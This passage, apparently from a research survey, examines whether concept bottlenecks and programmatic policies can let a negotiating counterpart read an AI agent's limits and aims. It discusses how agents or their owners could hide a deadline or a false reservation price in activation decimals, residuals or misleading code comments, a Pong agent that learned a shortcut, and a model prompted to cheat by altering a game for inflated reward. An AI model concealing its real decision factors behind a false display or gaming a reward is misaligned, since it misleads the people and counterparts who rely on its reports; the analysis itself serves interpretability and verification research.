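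Guide Labs' own steering method adds a concept's direction to the hidden states before they reach the module. At the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts tested failed to activate however strongly the researchers steered. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering. On two scales from 0 to 2, an AI judge gave the steered text an average of 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Asking for the concept in a prompt, using the version from before this training, had scored 0.91 and 1.59. Steering therefore put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the text was worse. These tests show some control over topics, but they didn't measure whether the module's displayed values explain a decision.

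A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised a different objection, that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even when the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Each contribution does change the output score by the stated amount, which partly answers the objection, but this doesn't show that the activation represents the concept it is labeled with.

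### Leakage

A concept can pass every test of its arithmetic and still leak information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose a buyer's agent has a concept called "seller is a business", and its activation is 0.99 in one negotiation and 0.95 in another. Anyone reading the display would take both as "yes". But suppose the agent's score for accepting the seller's price is

100 × activation − 97.

The score is 2 in the first negotiation and −2 in the second, so the agent accepts in the first and refuses in the second. The agent may have learned to use 0.99 when it faces a deadline and 0.95 when it doesn't. The deadline would then determine its decision without appearing on the display.

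Mahinpei and colleagues described this failure in 2021. It can arise without any intent to deceive, because the prediction loss falls with any signal that improves the output, while small changes in activation raise the concept loss only slightly. If the correct label is 1, the usual concept loss is 0.01 for an activation of 0.99 and 0.05 for 0.95. A modest improvement in predictions outweighs this increase. An owner who wanted to hide the deadline could also deliberately train the model to encode the signal this way.

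To fix this, Koh and colleagues trained the two parts of the model separately. The second part learns from the correct labels, which are all exactly 0 or 1, so it never learns a special meaning for 0.95. The first part is trained only to match the labels, so training doesn't reward it for encoding extra information in the decimals. The drawback is that the second part is never trained on the first part's imperfect predictions, which are its only input when the model is used.

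At the start of Steerling-8B's training, the program always replaced the model's named activations with the labels, but by the middle of the main run it did so only half the time. In a smaller trial, Guide Labs reduced this share to zero during the main run. The model's language ability didn't change, but the match between each concept's name and the words it promoted scored only about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the labels stayed in use half the time. The labels evidently did much to keep the concepts close to their names.

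Guide Labs phased out the labels in the final 150 billion tokens of training, because a model in use has none. The match stayed at about 3.8, which is encouraging. But that score considers only the words a concept promotes most strongly, so it could miss a deadline encoded in the decimals. Tests of whether the model detects its concepts have the same weakness, because they count both 0.95 and 0.99 as a detection. The overlap measure detects linear relationships between the named and unnamed parts, so it would also miss extra information that appeared only in a named concept.

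A more direct check is to round every named activation to 0 or 1, hold everything else fixed and see whether the agent's decisions change. In the example, both activations would become 1, and the agent would accept in both negotiations. But the decimals can also affect decisions for legitimate reasons, such as by reflecting the model's confidence. A tester could therefore train a separate program to predict the deadline from the decimals alone. If its predictions were better than chance among cases where the activation rounds to 1, the activation would contain information about the deadline.

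Adding unnamed concepts should also reduce leakage, because the model can use them to store useful information that the named concepts don't cover. But that information then has no label instead of a misleading one. By contrast, Concept Embedding Models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, recover accuracy by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of a single number, which leaves more room for information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

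### Other designs for language

Guide Labs describes several related designs, all at a much smaller scale. Sun and colleagues (2025) built concept bottlenecks into large language models, using ChatGPT to help define the concepts for narrow tasks such as sorting news stories and judging the sentiment of reviews. Backpack language models (2023) give each word several "sense" vectors that a reader can inspect, but the vectors are not named in advance.

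PRISM (2026), by Ley and colleagues, uses prototypes instead of concepts. It builds each prediction from a few learned patterns, each tied to a group of similar training examples. A counterpart might learn that an agent's refusal resembles certain past negotiations. That could reveal something about the agent's habits, but the sellers in those negotiations may have had quite different limits.

### What a "reservation price" concept would need

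Nearly all of Steerling-8B's named concepts describe what a text is about or how it is written. Science accounts for 38% of them and technology for 15%. Ismail and colleagues give "legal", "medical", "politeness" and "apology" as sample labels. The eight alignment labels also describe passages of text rather than the model's own aims.

A library built in this way could easily include a concept called "reservation price". It would activate when the model read or wrote about reservation prices, for example in an economics textbook. It would also activate when a seller's agent discussed the buyer's limit, and it could stay silent while the agent refused an offer without giving a reason. For a counterpart, the concept would need labels of a different kind:

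- a number, because "present" or "absent" says nothing about the price;
- the party whose limit it is;
- the moment it applies to.

The original form of the bottleneck could use such labels well. Suppose a seller's agent has two named quantities, the buyer's final offer and its own limit, and its score for accepting is

offer − limit.

With a limit of 88, an offer of 90 scores 2, and the agent accepts. An offer of 85 scores −3, and the agent refuses. If this formula makes the decision and receives no other information, a counterpart who reads the limit knows which offers the agent will accept. Steerling-8B's activations run from 0 to 1, so on a scale from 0 to 200 the limit would appear as 0.44. That makes leakage harder to remove, because the decimals now encode the price, and a tester could round the limit to the nearest dollar but not to "yes" or "no".

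The labels could come from three sources. One is simulated negotiations, where designers can assign each agent a limit, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did, and so know the correct label from the start. But language models sometimes break the limits in their instructions, and then the label describes the instruction rather than the behaviour.

A tester could instead measure the limit by making final offers. If the limit lies between 50 and 150, seven offers are enough to find it to within 1, because each answer halves the range. The tester has to return the agent to the same state before every offer, so that earlier offers don't change its expectations. Labelling 10,000 situations would take 70,000 runs, and the tester would have to repeat at least some of them as training changed the agent.

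The third source of labels is the agent's owner, who knows the limits used in real deals but may profit from a false display. If the owner labelled every true limit of 88 as 95, training would teach the model to display 95. The decision formula would then produce the wrong choices for offers between 88 and 95, unless information about the true limit reached the decision by another route. A counterpart would therefore want to see how the owner produced the labels and to test the finished agent with offers in that range.

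Labels for a goal are harder to produce. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that no series of offers would reveal the goal, so whoever wrote the labels would already have to know it.

Guide Labs suggests that future training could reward a model for which concepts it uses to decide, as well as for what it writes. This could teach a bargaining agent to display a false limit. If training rewarded the agent both for profit and for displaying a modest limit, it could get the most reward by displaying a limit of 88 while acting on a limit of 95, with the difference stored in the unnamed concepts, the residual or the decimals.

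## Acting agents with concept bottlenecks

Concept bottlenecks are easier to build into game-playing agents than into language models. In a simple game, only a few quantities matter, such as the position of a ball, and the game program stores their true values, so correct labels take almost no effort to obtain. Researchers have built agents that choose their moves partly or wholly from such named quantities and have tested them in video games and on small robots.

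### Objects, relations and a tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot chooses each move in three steps:

1. An extractor turns the screen into a list of objects, with properties such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
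2. Fixed formulas turn the objects into relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector picks a move using these relations and any object properties that the designer passes along.

In a skiing game, one SCoBot steers right when the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

The action selector starts as a small neural network, with two layers of 64 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. An algorithm called VIPER then trains a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree chooses a move through a series of yes-or-no tests on the named quantities, so a reader can follow how it reached any decision. But the agent has to use the tree itself to play. If an owner published the tree but ran the network, the tree would be only a post-hoc explanation, and a counterpart would need to know how often the two disagreed.

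People can also guide a SCoBot before training by deleting objects, relations or moves that seem irrelevant and by adding rewards calculated from the relations.

### Nine Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games for 20 million frames each, with three random seeds per game. They compared them with ordinary deep agents, which learn from the screen image:

| Game | Ordinary agent | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Random play | Human |
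|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 23 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
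| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

The unguided SCoBots did at least as well as the ordinary agents in eight games, although in Bowling and Pong the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. The guided ones received extra rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing that the ordinary agents did not. The ordinary agents had also scored higher on an older version of the games with different training settings, reaching 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The table is therefore stronger evidence that named concepts need not hurt play much in simple games than that they improve it.

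It also leaves out the hardest step, which is finding the objects in the image. The SCoBots got them from a tool called OCAtari, which read them almost perfectly from the game's memory. To imitate a worse extractor, the researchers hid objects 5% of the time and added random errors of about three pixels to their positions. Only the Kangaroo agents did noticeably worse, but this test used the neural network to select actions, not the tree. A list of objects is also not enough for some games, such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to find a way through a maze.

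In another test, the researchers removed the relations and kept only the object properties. The trees performed worse in six games and the networks in only one, because a network can compute distances from the objects' positions itself. A short list of displayed relations therefore doesn't show which relations an agent uses unless the reader can also follow the action selector.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

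In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the other player misses. Both kinds of agent played it better than the human in the comparison. For the ordinary agents, the researchers made post-hoc importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a decision. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to be playing sensibly.

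Oddly, the unguided SCoBot's tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the enemy's, and made little use of the ball. The researchers found that the game's programmers had made the enemy follow the ball's height with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball was 99.6%. An agent could therefore do well by copying the enemy. The enemy's paddle is also a steadier guide than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

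A tree that imitates a network could pick one of two nearly identical signals by chance, so the tree alone doesn't prove that the agents depended on the enemy. The researchers tested whether they did by making the enemy invisible while it kept playing. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human scores 100, the ordinary agent and the unguided SCoBot both scored slightly over 100 in normal Pong but fell to about 0 when the enemy was hidden. Results from a version where the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball also cast doubt on the importance maps.

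To fix the problem, the researchers removed the enemy from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent scored 17.5 in the normal game, about the same as before, and could also play when the enemy was invisible. It won by hitting steep shots that the enemy struggled to return.

The SCoBot still learned the shortcut, but its bottleneck let a reader notice it. The importance maps did show that the agent was attending to the enemy, but they didn't show which comparison the agent was making.

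### Whether teammates coordinate, and on what

When several agents act together, named concepts can describe teammates as well as objects. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained agents that chose every action from their own estimates of such concepts, with no residual. Training minimized

reward loss + λ × concept loss,

where the game supplied the correct concepts and λ set how much accuracy counted. The agents performed as well as ordinary ones when λ was 0.5 or less. At 5 or more, learning the concepts crowded out learning the task, and performance collapsed in most of the games.

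In one game, two agents fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it in a shared kitchen. Grupen overwrote all of each agent's estimates about its teammate. Reward collapsed for a pair that had divided the work, with one agent bringing tomatoes to the pot and the other handling dishes. A second pair, which worked independently on opposite sides of the kitchen, lost no reward. Both pairs could complete the task, so reward alone would not have revealed this difference.

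Grupen then overwrote one concept at a time. The cooperating pair relied on the direction the teammate was facing, and overwriting any other fact about the teammate made little difference. The reward fell even when the replacement was a direction that the agents had often estimated during normal play. This suggests that confusion from unfamiliar values, the problem that Guide Labs' validity condition addresses, was not the only cause. When Grupen trained new agents without the direction concept, they instead relied on whether the teammate was carrying soup.

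The effects of edits can also be misleading. In another game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, so each agent would rather eat while others clean. Under the edits, the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together, as if the two were cooperating. A closer comparison of the edits suggested that Agent 1 was responding to Agent 4, which was cleaning the river. Agent 1 used its estimates of the pollution level and the direction Agent 4 was facing to decide when to go and eat. Overwriting either estimate disrupted this routine and made Agent 1 collide with Agent 2.

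A buyer could ask for a similar test of a seller's agent. If overwriting the agent's estimate of the buyer's budget changed the asking price, the agent would be setting the price according to what it thought the buyer could afford. The test wouldn't show the buyer the lowest price the seller would accept.

### Concepts without names

Two later methods scored better on harder tasks but made their concepts less readable. Researchers tested both methods on foraging and StarCraft. In foraging, agents on a 10-by-10 grid see only nearby squares and sometimes have to combine their skill levels to collect food. In StarCraft, a combat game, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI.

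Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 16 concepts in the mixer, a network that combines the agents' estimates of how good their own actions are into one estimate for the team. Across five runs, the method's average win rate on the hardest StarCraft maps was nearly 20% higher than that of earlier methods. They describe how an expert could correct a concept, for example by raising its activation from 0.1 to 1. But in methods of this kind, the mixer is used only during training and each agent acts on its own estimates, so editing a concept after training would change the estimated value of the team's actions without changing the actions.

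*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the concepts inside the agents, which use them to calculate the value of each action. The agents won more than 90% of battles on a map with eight units against nine, but performance there dropped sharply when each agent had only eight concepts.

Training requires these concepts to contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent observes. The researchers work out what each concept represents only afterwards, so the labels are post-hoc, like those of Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts. In one battle, "Concept 9" was associated with a particular enemy unit, and its activation jumped as the team began a counter-attack. Some of the apparent patterns are faint. Sun and colleagues describe one agent as depending more on a teammate that was chasing an enemy, but the measured share of its dependence rose only from about 0.50 to 0.54.

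### Agents with opponents

The foraging, cooking and StarCraft tasks all reward agents for their team's success, so an agent has no reason to hide anything from its teammates. None of these studies tested bargaining, but three included opponents.

Grupen trained two teams to capture each other's flag. Overwriting the red agents' concepts showed that, when their team first began to win, one agent relied on its estimates of itself, its own flag and the blue attacker, while the other relied on its estimates of both flags and every other agent. Grupen inferred that the first was defending and the second attacking, and watching them play confirmed this.

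Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained only the defenders in a game of tag where attackers try to reach a location and defenders try to tag them first. In simulated two-against-two games, defenders restricted to named concepts won 83% of the time, compared with 51% for defenders with fewer concepts and an unnamed residual, and 19% for ordinary defenders. On real robots, the restricted defenders' win rate fell to 25%, but rose to 95% when a program corrected their concepts during play.

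One of their concepts, "Target", is close to a statement of the defender's aim, because it identifies the attacker that the defender should pursue. It also affects behaviour, since the defenders won less often when the researchers forced both to have the same target. But its training labels came from a simple rule: choose the nearest attacker and stay with it until somebody tags it. The concept therefore estimates which attacker the rule would choose, which may not be the one the defender is pursuing. The estimate differed from the rule's choice 20% of the time in simulation and 92% of the time on the robots. The attackers followed fixed scripts, so they couldn't have exploited the display anyway.

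*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) includes the test closest to bargaining, a game of deception. A team of agents gains by getting close to a target, which is one of two landmarks, and by keeping an adversary away from it. The team receives a signal that helps it identify the target, but the adversary has to guess from the team's movements, so the team has a reason to disguise where it is going.

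Each agent has a layer of named beliefs about which landmark is the target and how much weight each agent's distance from it carries in the team's reward. This layer is trained only on the true answers and is unaffected by the agent's reward, so the agent can't learn to display a false belief to increase its reward. This addresses one worry about bargaining agents, that training them for profit would also train them to falsify their displays, although an owner could remove the safeguard.

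Oguntola and colleagues also rewarded some agents for predicting what the others believed. When the team received this reward, its average score rose from 2.21 to 2.76 and the adversary's fell from −15.17 to −17.78. When the adversary received it instead, its score rose to −14.01 and the team's fell to 1.64. These are preliminary results from five runs of one simple game. The agents had access to one another's beliefs only during training, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave if an opponent could read their beliefs during play.

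These agents also have an unnamed residual, and training penalizes it for sharing information with the named beliefs. The penalty stops the residual from duplicating a belief, but a bargaining agent's residual could still hide other information that affects its decisions. Suppose a seller displays its true minimum of 88, while the residual holds a secret instruction to demand 7 more. If the owner sets this mark-up independently of the minimum, the two share no information and the penalty is zero, yet the seller would refuse an offer of 90.

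### Reading the inputs and reading the aim

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong result a case of goal misalignment, in which an agent pursues a side-goal that happened to match the intended goal during training. But the tree shows only that the agent used the enemy's paddle to choose its moves, not why. A person who couldn't see the ball clearly might also watch the enemy's paddle while still trying to return the ball. An agent trying to return the ball could therefore have the same tree as one trying to line up with the enemy. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even though the tree describes the agent's behaviour completely.

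The aim is also missing from the finished agent in Kangaroo. In this game, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The guided SCoBots completed the level after the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey. That reward was a readable formula, but only the training program used it.

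Even someone who had read the reward formula could have misjudged how the agent would behave. In Skiing, the researchers first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, hoping the agent would ski between them. It learned to stop between the flags and stay there. They had to add a reward for speed before it would go down the slope.

An agent's reservation value, the worst offer it will accept, can be easier to find than its aim. Suppose a seller uses a decision tree with two named quantities, the buyer's final offer and the best offer from anyone else, and accepts if the buyer's offer is at least 3 higher. If the best other offer is 85, the seller's limit is 88, even though no variable in the tree holds that number. The buyer can calculate this limit without knowing why the seller requires the extra 3.

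But the calculation depends on the 85 being true. In the Atari experiments, the researchers took the objects directly from the game's memory. In a negotiation, the best other offer is usually private information, and the seller's owner would supply it.

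## Building the agent as a program

The decision trees in the Atari experiments were small programmatic policies, which are rules, written as source code, for choosing actions. Because the code itself makes the decisions, a counterpart who has it can work out how the agent would respond to any offer before making it.

### Two bargaining programs

Suppose a seller's agent has four rounds to agree on a price. In each round the buyer makes an offer, and the program decides whether to accept it. One way to write the program is to name the limit:

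```
LIMIT = 88

accept(offer, round):
    if round < 4:
        return offer >= LIMIT + 10
    return offer >= LIMIT
```

Another way is to write a concession schedule, which starts at an asking price of 144 and moves halfway towards 80 after each round:

```
accept(offer, round):
    ask = 144
    repeat (round - 1) times:
        ask = (ask + 80) / 2
    return offer >= ask
```

The buyer wants to prove that the seller accepts any price of at least r by the last round, and to find the smallest such r. With the named limit, the proof takes two steps. In round 4 the test "round < 4" fails, so the program reaches its last line and accepts any offer of 88 or more. In earlier rounds it demands 98, so it never accepts less than 88, which makes 88 the smallest r.

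With the schedule, the buyer has to follow the loop. The gap between the asking price and 80 starts at 64 and halves each round, so in round t

ask = 80 + 64 / 2^(t − 1).

The asking prices are therefore 144, 112, 96 and 88. The program accepts 88 or more in round 4, and since the asking price only falls, it accepts nothing lower in earlier rounds. The smallest r is again 88, even though the lowest price in the code is 80.

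The two programs behave differently if the talks run longer. With six rounds, the program with the named limit still rejects anything below 88, but the program with the schedule goes down to 82, because its limit depends on a deadline that appears nowhere in the code.

Both proofs assume that nothing outside the program can change its numbers or override its answer. If the first line were "LIMIT = owner's current setting", the buyer could prove only that the seller accepts any price at or above that setting, and would still have to find out what the setting was. A seller's program that took the buyer's name as an input could also have a different limit for each buyer. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a study of programs that control groups of agents, every agent runs the same code, but the code takes the agent's number as an input, so one agent can clean while another gathers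 food.

### Imitating a neural network

A developer can write a seller this simple without machine learning. For harder tasks, developers have to search for a good program, which is difficult because a small edit can change a program's results drastically. The older solution is to train a neural network to do the task and then look for a program that imitates it. The network supplies a correct action for each situation, and matching those actions is easier than optimizing for a reward that comes at the end of a long task.

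Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to drive a simulated racing car:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a neural driver.
2. The researchers write a sketch, a template that restricts the programs the search may consider. Theirs allowed if-then rules that choose between standard feedback controllers, with the conditions and numbers left blank.
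3. The search tries programs similar to the current one and adjusts their numbers until their actions are close to the network's in a set of recorded situations.
4. The new program drives a lap. The researchers add the situations it meets to the set, along with what the network would have done in each.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the program stops improving. Step 4 matters because a half-finished program may steer toward a wall, which the trained network never does, so recordings of the network alone would not show how to recover. Without this step, or without the sketch, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap.

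The program for the accelerator fits on three lines and uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The programs were slower than the networks, taking 62 seconds a lap instead of 54 on the easier track and 159 instead of 110 on the harder one. But on four new tracks the programs finished every race, while the networks crashed in all of them.

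Verma and colleagues also proved that the accelerator program's output stays between about −54.5 and 53. They concede that the bound is not very useful, because the simulator cuts off extreme values. An owner could give a buyer a proof that is just as unhelpful, such as one showing that the seller accepts any price of at least 500.

### Proofs that found what tests had missed

VIPER, the algorithm that produced the Atari agents' trees, also imitates a network, but it concentrates on the situations where a mistake is costly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, gave each situation s the weight

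V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward that follows if the network acts as usual, and Q(s, a) is the total if the agent takes action a first. Suppose a seller will earn 40 by accepting a final offer and nothing by refusing. The weight is 40. If refusing would still earn 39, the weight is 1. VIPER repeatedly lets the current tree play, records what the network would have done, and trains a new tree on a sample in which the heavier situations appear more often. In Pong, it reached a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, where the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967.

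Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that a tree would never lose. They built a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent, and extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. They wrote the tree and the ball's motion as a set of inequalities and used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for a starting position from which the tree would lose. Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one rule at the top of the tree and ran the search again, and Z3 proved that no losing position remained within the range of starting positions they had specified. Each check took less than five seconds.

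A buyer could use the same method on a seller's tree that is too large to read. The buyer would have Z3 search for an offer of at least 88 that the tree refuses in the last round. If no such offer exists, the buyer has proved that the tree accepts every offer of at least 88 in that round. But the researchers could not prove that their tree would win at the real Atari game, because they had no formula for how that game behaves. Similarly, a buyer can prove how the seller will answer an offer without modeling the market, but proving how the negotiation will end also requires a model of the other party.

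### Learning the program without a teacher

Imitation can lose much of the network's skill. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) reports that VIPER's trees, when limited to a depth of six, scored 0.55 on a task called DoorKey, while the network they imitated scored 0.97.

DiPRL learns an if-else program directly. It starts with a weighted mixture of many possible program structures, which gradient-based training can adjust in small steps, as it would a neural network. An earlier method, π-PRL, did the same but kept only the most likely structure at the end, discarding what the others had learned. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, this last step cut the reward from 363 to −506, and further training raised it only to −224.

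Hu and colleagues instead penalize the mixture's entropy H, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the structures. They show that the discarded structures' total probability is at most H, so if H has fallen to 0.01 by the end, the final step discards at most 1% of the mixture. DiPRL scored 0.95 on DoorKey and 220 in the maze. Its programs contain only if-else rules, so they may not be able to perform tasks that need loops or timing.

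### Letting a language model write the code

In the newer approach, a language model writes the program, sees how it performs and revises it. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, applied this to competitive games at Google DeepMind. Their method, CSRO, builds up a collection of programs:

1. Every program in the collection plays every other, and the results form a table of payoffs.
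2. A solver finds an equilibrium of that table, a mixture of the programs that none of them can beat on average.
3. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules of the game and either the source code of the programs in the mixture or a summary of how they play. Its task is to write a program that beats them.
4. The new program plays against the mixture. In one version of the method, if it loses, the model sees the score and tries again, up to ten times. Another version uses AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves many variants of a program at once, and the simplest skips revision.
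5. The new program joins the collection, and the cycle starts again, for 20 cycles in all.

One test was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws. Playing at random never loses on average, but it doesn't win either, so a good player has to detect patterns in the opponent's choices. The opponents were 43 hand-written bots from programming competitions. The table gives wins minus losses per match, and the aggregate score adds the average result to the worst one:

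| Player | Average over 43 bots | Worst result against one bot | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, revised after losses | 159.8 | −37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, no revision | 130.2 | −66.7 | 63.5 |
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | −25.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B choosing every throw | 193.2 | −67.2 | 126.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B choosing every throw | 201.0 | −45.8 | 155.2 |
| Neural networks trained in a similar cycle | −108.9 | −423.2 | −532.1 |

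The programs did far better than the neural networks, but a plain language-model agent, which predicts the next throw from the history, scored higher. The Gemma 3 agent's lead over the programs is smaller than the variation between CSRO's runs, but the Chinchilla agent's lead is clear. A learning algorithm that uses no language model also beat the programs, scoring 148.5. The programs' advantage is that they play without calling a language model, while the plain agents need 1,000 calls per match.

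The second test was 100 hands of Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. The AlphaEvolve version had an aggregate score of 44.9, compared with 39.8 for a computed equilibrium strategy and −45.0 for the neural networks. It outscored the equilibrium strategy by winning more against a player who always calls. This test is weaker evidence than the first because it had only three opponents, two of which followed a single fixed rule.

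CSRO also shows a risk of disclosing a program. Step 3 is a method for exploiting an opponent whose code is known, and a buyer could use it against a seller. Even without a language model, a buyer who knows the concession schedule can easily see that the best response is to wait until round 4 and offer 88. Programs that read each other's code before play can adapt their behavior to it.

### Comments are not the program

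Hennes and colleagues describe the resulting policies as fully interpretable because they consist of commented source code. The published programs support this claim only in part. The program with the best average in rock-paper-scissors is about 340 lines long and runs 32 predictors at once. It weights each predictor's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice the score has 32 times the influence. A programmer can follow all of this, but it takes some patience.

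The comments are less reliable. The comments at the top of the best poker program describe a strategy built on a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code has no such parameter. It estimates the expected winnings from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. In the rock-paper-scissors program, the comments call one predictor the most critical, but that predictor makes no prediction in some situations because of a mismatch between how the code stores past moves and how it looks them up. Both errors seem unintentional, but a seller's owner could easily add a false comment on purpose, such as "never holds out for more than 88". A counterpart should therefore delete the comments before reading the code, and be equally suspicious of variable names.

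### The same instruction, different conduct

Reading an agent's code can still reveal differences that don't appear in the developer's instructions. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write programs for ten agents in a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. All ten agents ran the same program, which the model revised three times. The instruction was always to maximize the reward per agent. After each attempt, the model received only the average reward in one condition, while in the other it also received measures such as how equally the agents shared the reward.

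With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the extra measures raised the group's total reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75, although the ranges across runs overlapped. Gallego's explanation is that too few cleaners and too many cleaners can produce the same low reward, so the reward alone doesn't show whether the program should assign more or fewer. The code supports this explanation, since programs written from the reward alone assigned a fixed set of cleaners, while those written with the extra measures sent more agents to clean as pollution rose.

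In a separate experiment, Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to cheat. It found five ways for a program to alter the game, which raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the measures of social welfare. These programs looked excellent judged by their scores, but someone reading the code might have noticed the lines that changed the game.

### What the code leaves out

Like the Atari agents' trees, a complete program can omit the agent's goal. One of DiPRL's programs balances a pole on a moving cart with a single rule, which pushes the cart left if a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed is above a threshold, and right otherwise. The program earns a perfect score, but nothing in it refers to keeping the pole upright. The two bargaining programs also don't include the reason for their limit of 88.

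Some programs do include an aim. The poker program scores each action by its expected winnings and picks the one with the highest score, so a reader can see what it maximizes. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a language model writes the rules of a game as code, along with a value function that scores positions, and a search algorithm uses both to choose moves. A seller built this way could have a readable formula for what it values, but its actions would come from a search through many possible negotiations, so a buyer could no longer find its limit by reading a few lines. The developer has to choose whether the aim or the limit will be easy to read, or else write the limit as a separate rule that overrides the search.

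### Whether people can read these programs

Researchers have seldom tested whether people understand programmatic policies. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests this is because participants have to know both the task and how to program. It proposes a measure called LINT that uses language models instead of human readers. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also avoids human studies, by using a program's running time and memory as stand-ins for how hard it is to understand, though neither would have revealed the missing "bravery" parameter.

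*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a user study that gave 15 people a decision tree, a list of rules and a very simple neural network for the pole-balancing task, and asked them to predict each one's decisions. The study measured whether people can trace a small program for given inputs. A buyer has the harder job of finding the lowest price the program will accept, which means working backwards from the decision to the input.

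Hu and colleagues leave human studies of DiPRL to future work and warn that people may trust a program too much because its syntax is readable. Size is another obstacle, since VIPER needed a tree of 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot almost as well as a neural network did. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can always trace the rules behind one decision in such a tree but could not carry out the tree's computations unaided. This matters less than it seems for a bargaining agent, as long as a tool like Z3 can still answer the one question about the limit. Z3 checked Bastani and colleagues' trees quickly because they consist of simple comparisons, but code with long loops and a memory of past rounds can be much harder to check.

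### The hardest tasks so far

The most demanding games that programs without neural networks have played well are probably those in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave language models tools for writing and running code, and two hours to write a program that could cooperate with partners it had never met. In one version of Yokai, a card game that tests memory and inference about a partner's knowledge, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9 with partners from separate runs. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in an earlier sample of 25 games.

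In Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, the best programs scored 21.9 when paired with themselves, compared with about 24.5 for the best neural networks. Chirra and colleagues suspect the programs scored lower because it is hard to write down how a player's beliefs should change over a long game. When they trained neural networks to play well while also imitating the programs, the score rose to 24.3, but the resulting agents were still networks, not programs. They also used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret the programs, even though they were experts and had the source code. All these games are cooperative, so none of them rewarded a program for concealing anything.

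Programs that can handle open-ended conversation are further off. In *AutoHarness* (2026), a language model wrote complete programs for 16 single-player text games. The programs beat GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning in three games, tied in eight and lost in five. The researchers left out two-player games, which are much harder to play with a fixed program because a player has to reason about the opponent. A negotiation also involves free-form language, and a short program can compare 90 with 88 but cannot reliably interpret "I could stretch to 90 if you throw in delivery." Most of the programs described above avoided this problem because they received positions, cards or sensor readings as ready-made symbols. A neurosymbolic system could translate the message for the program, but the buyer would then have to check the translation as well.

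The language model that writes a program is also as opaque as any other. This does not affect the buyer's proof if the model has finished its work, as in the experiments of Chirra and colleagues, where the programs ran without further calls to the model. If the model can rewrite the program between rounds, the proof covers only the version the buyer checked, and the seller's real limit depends on what the model might write next.

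## Reading a counterpart's program before play

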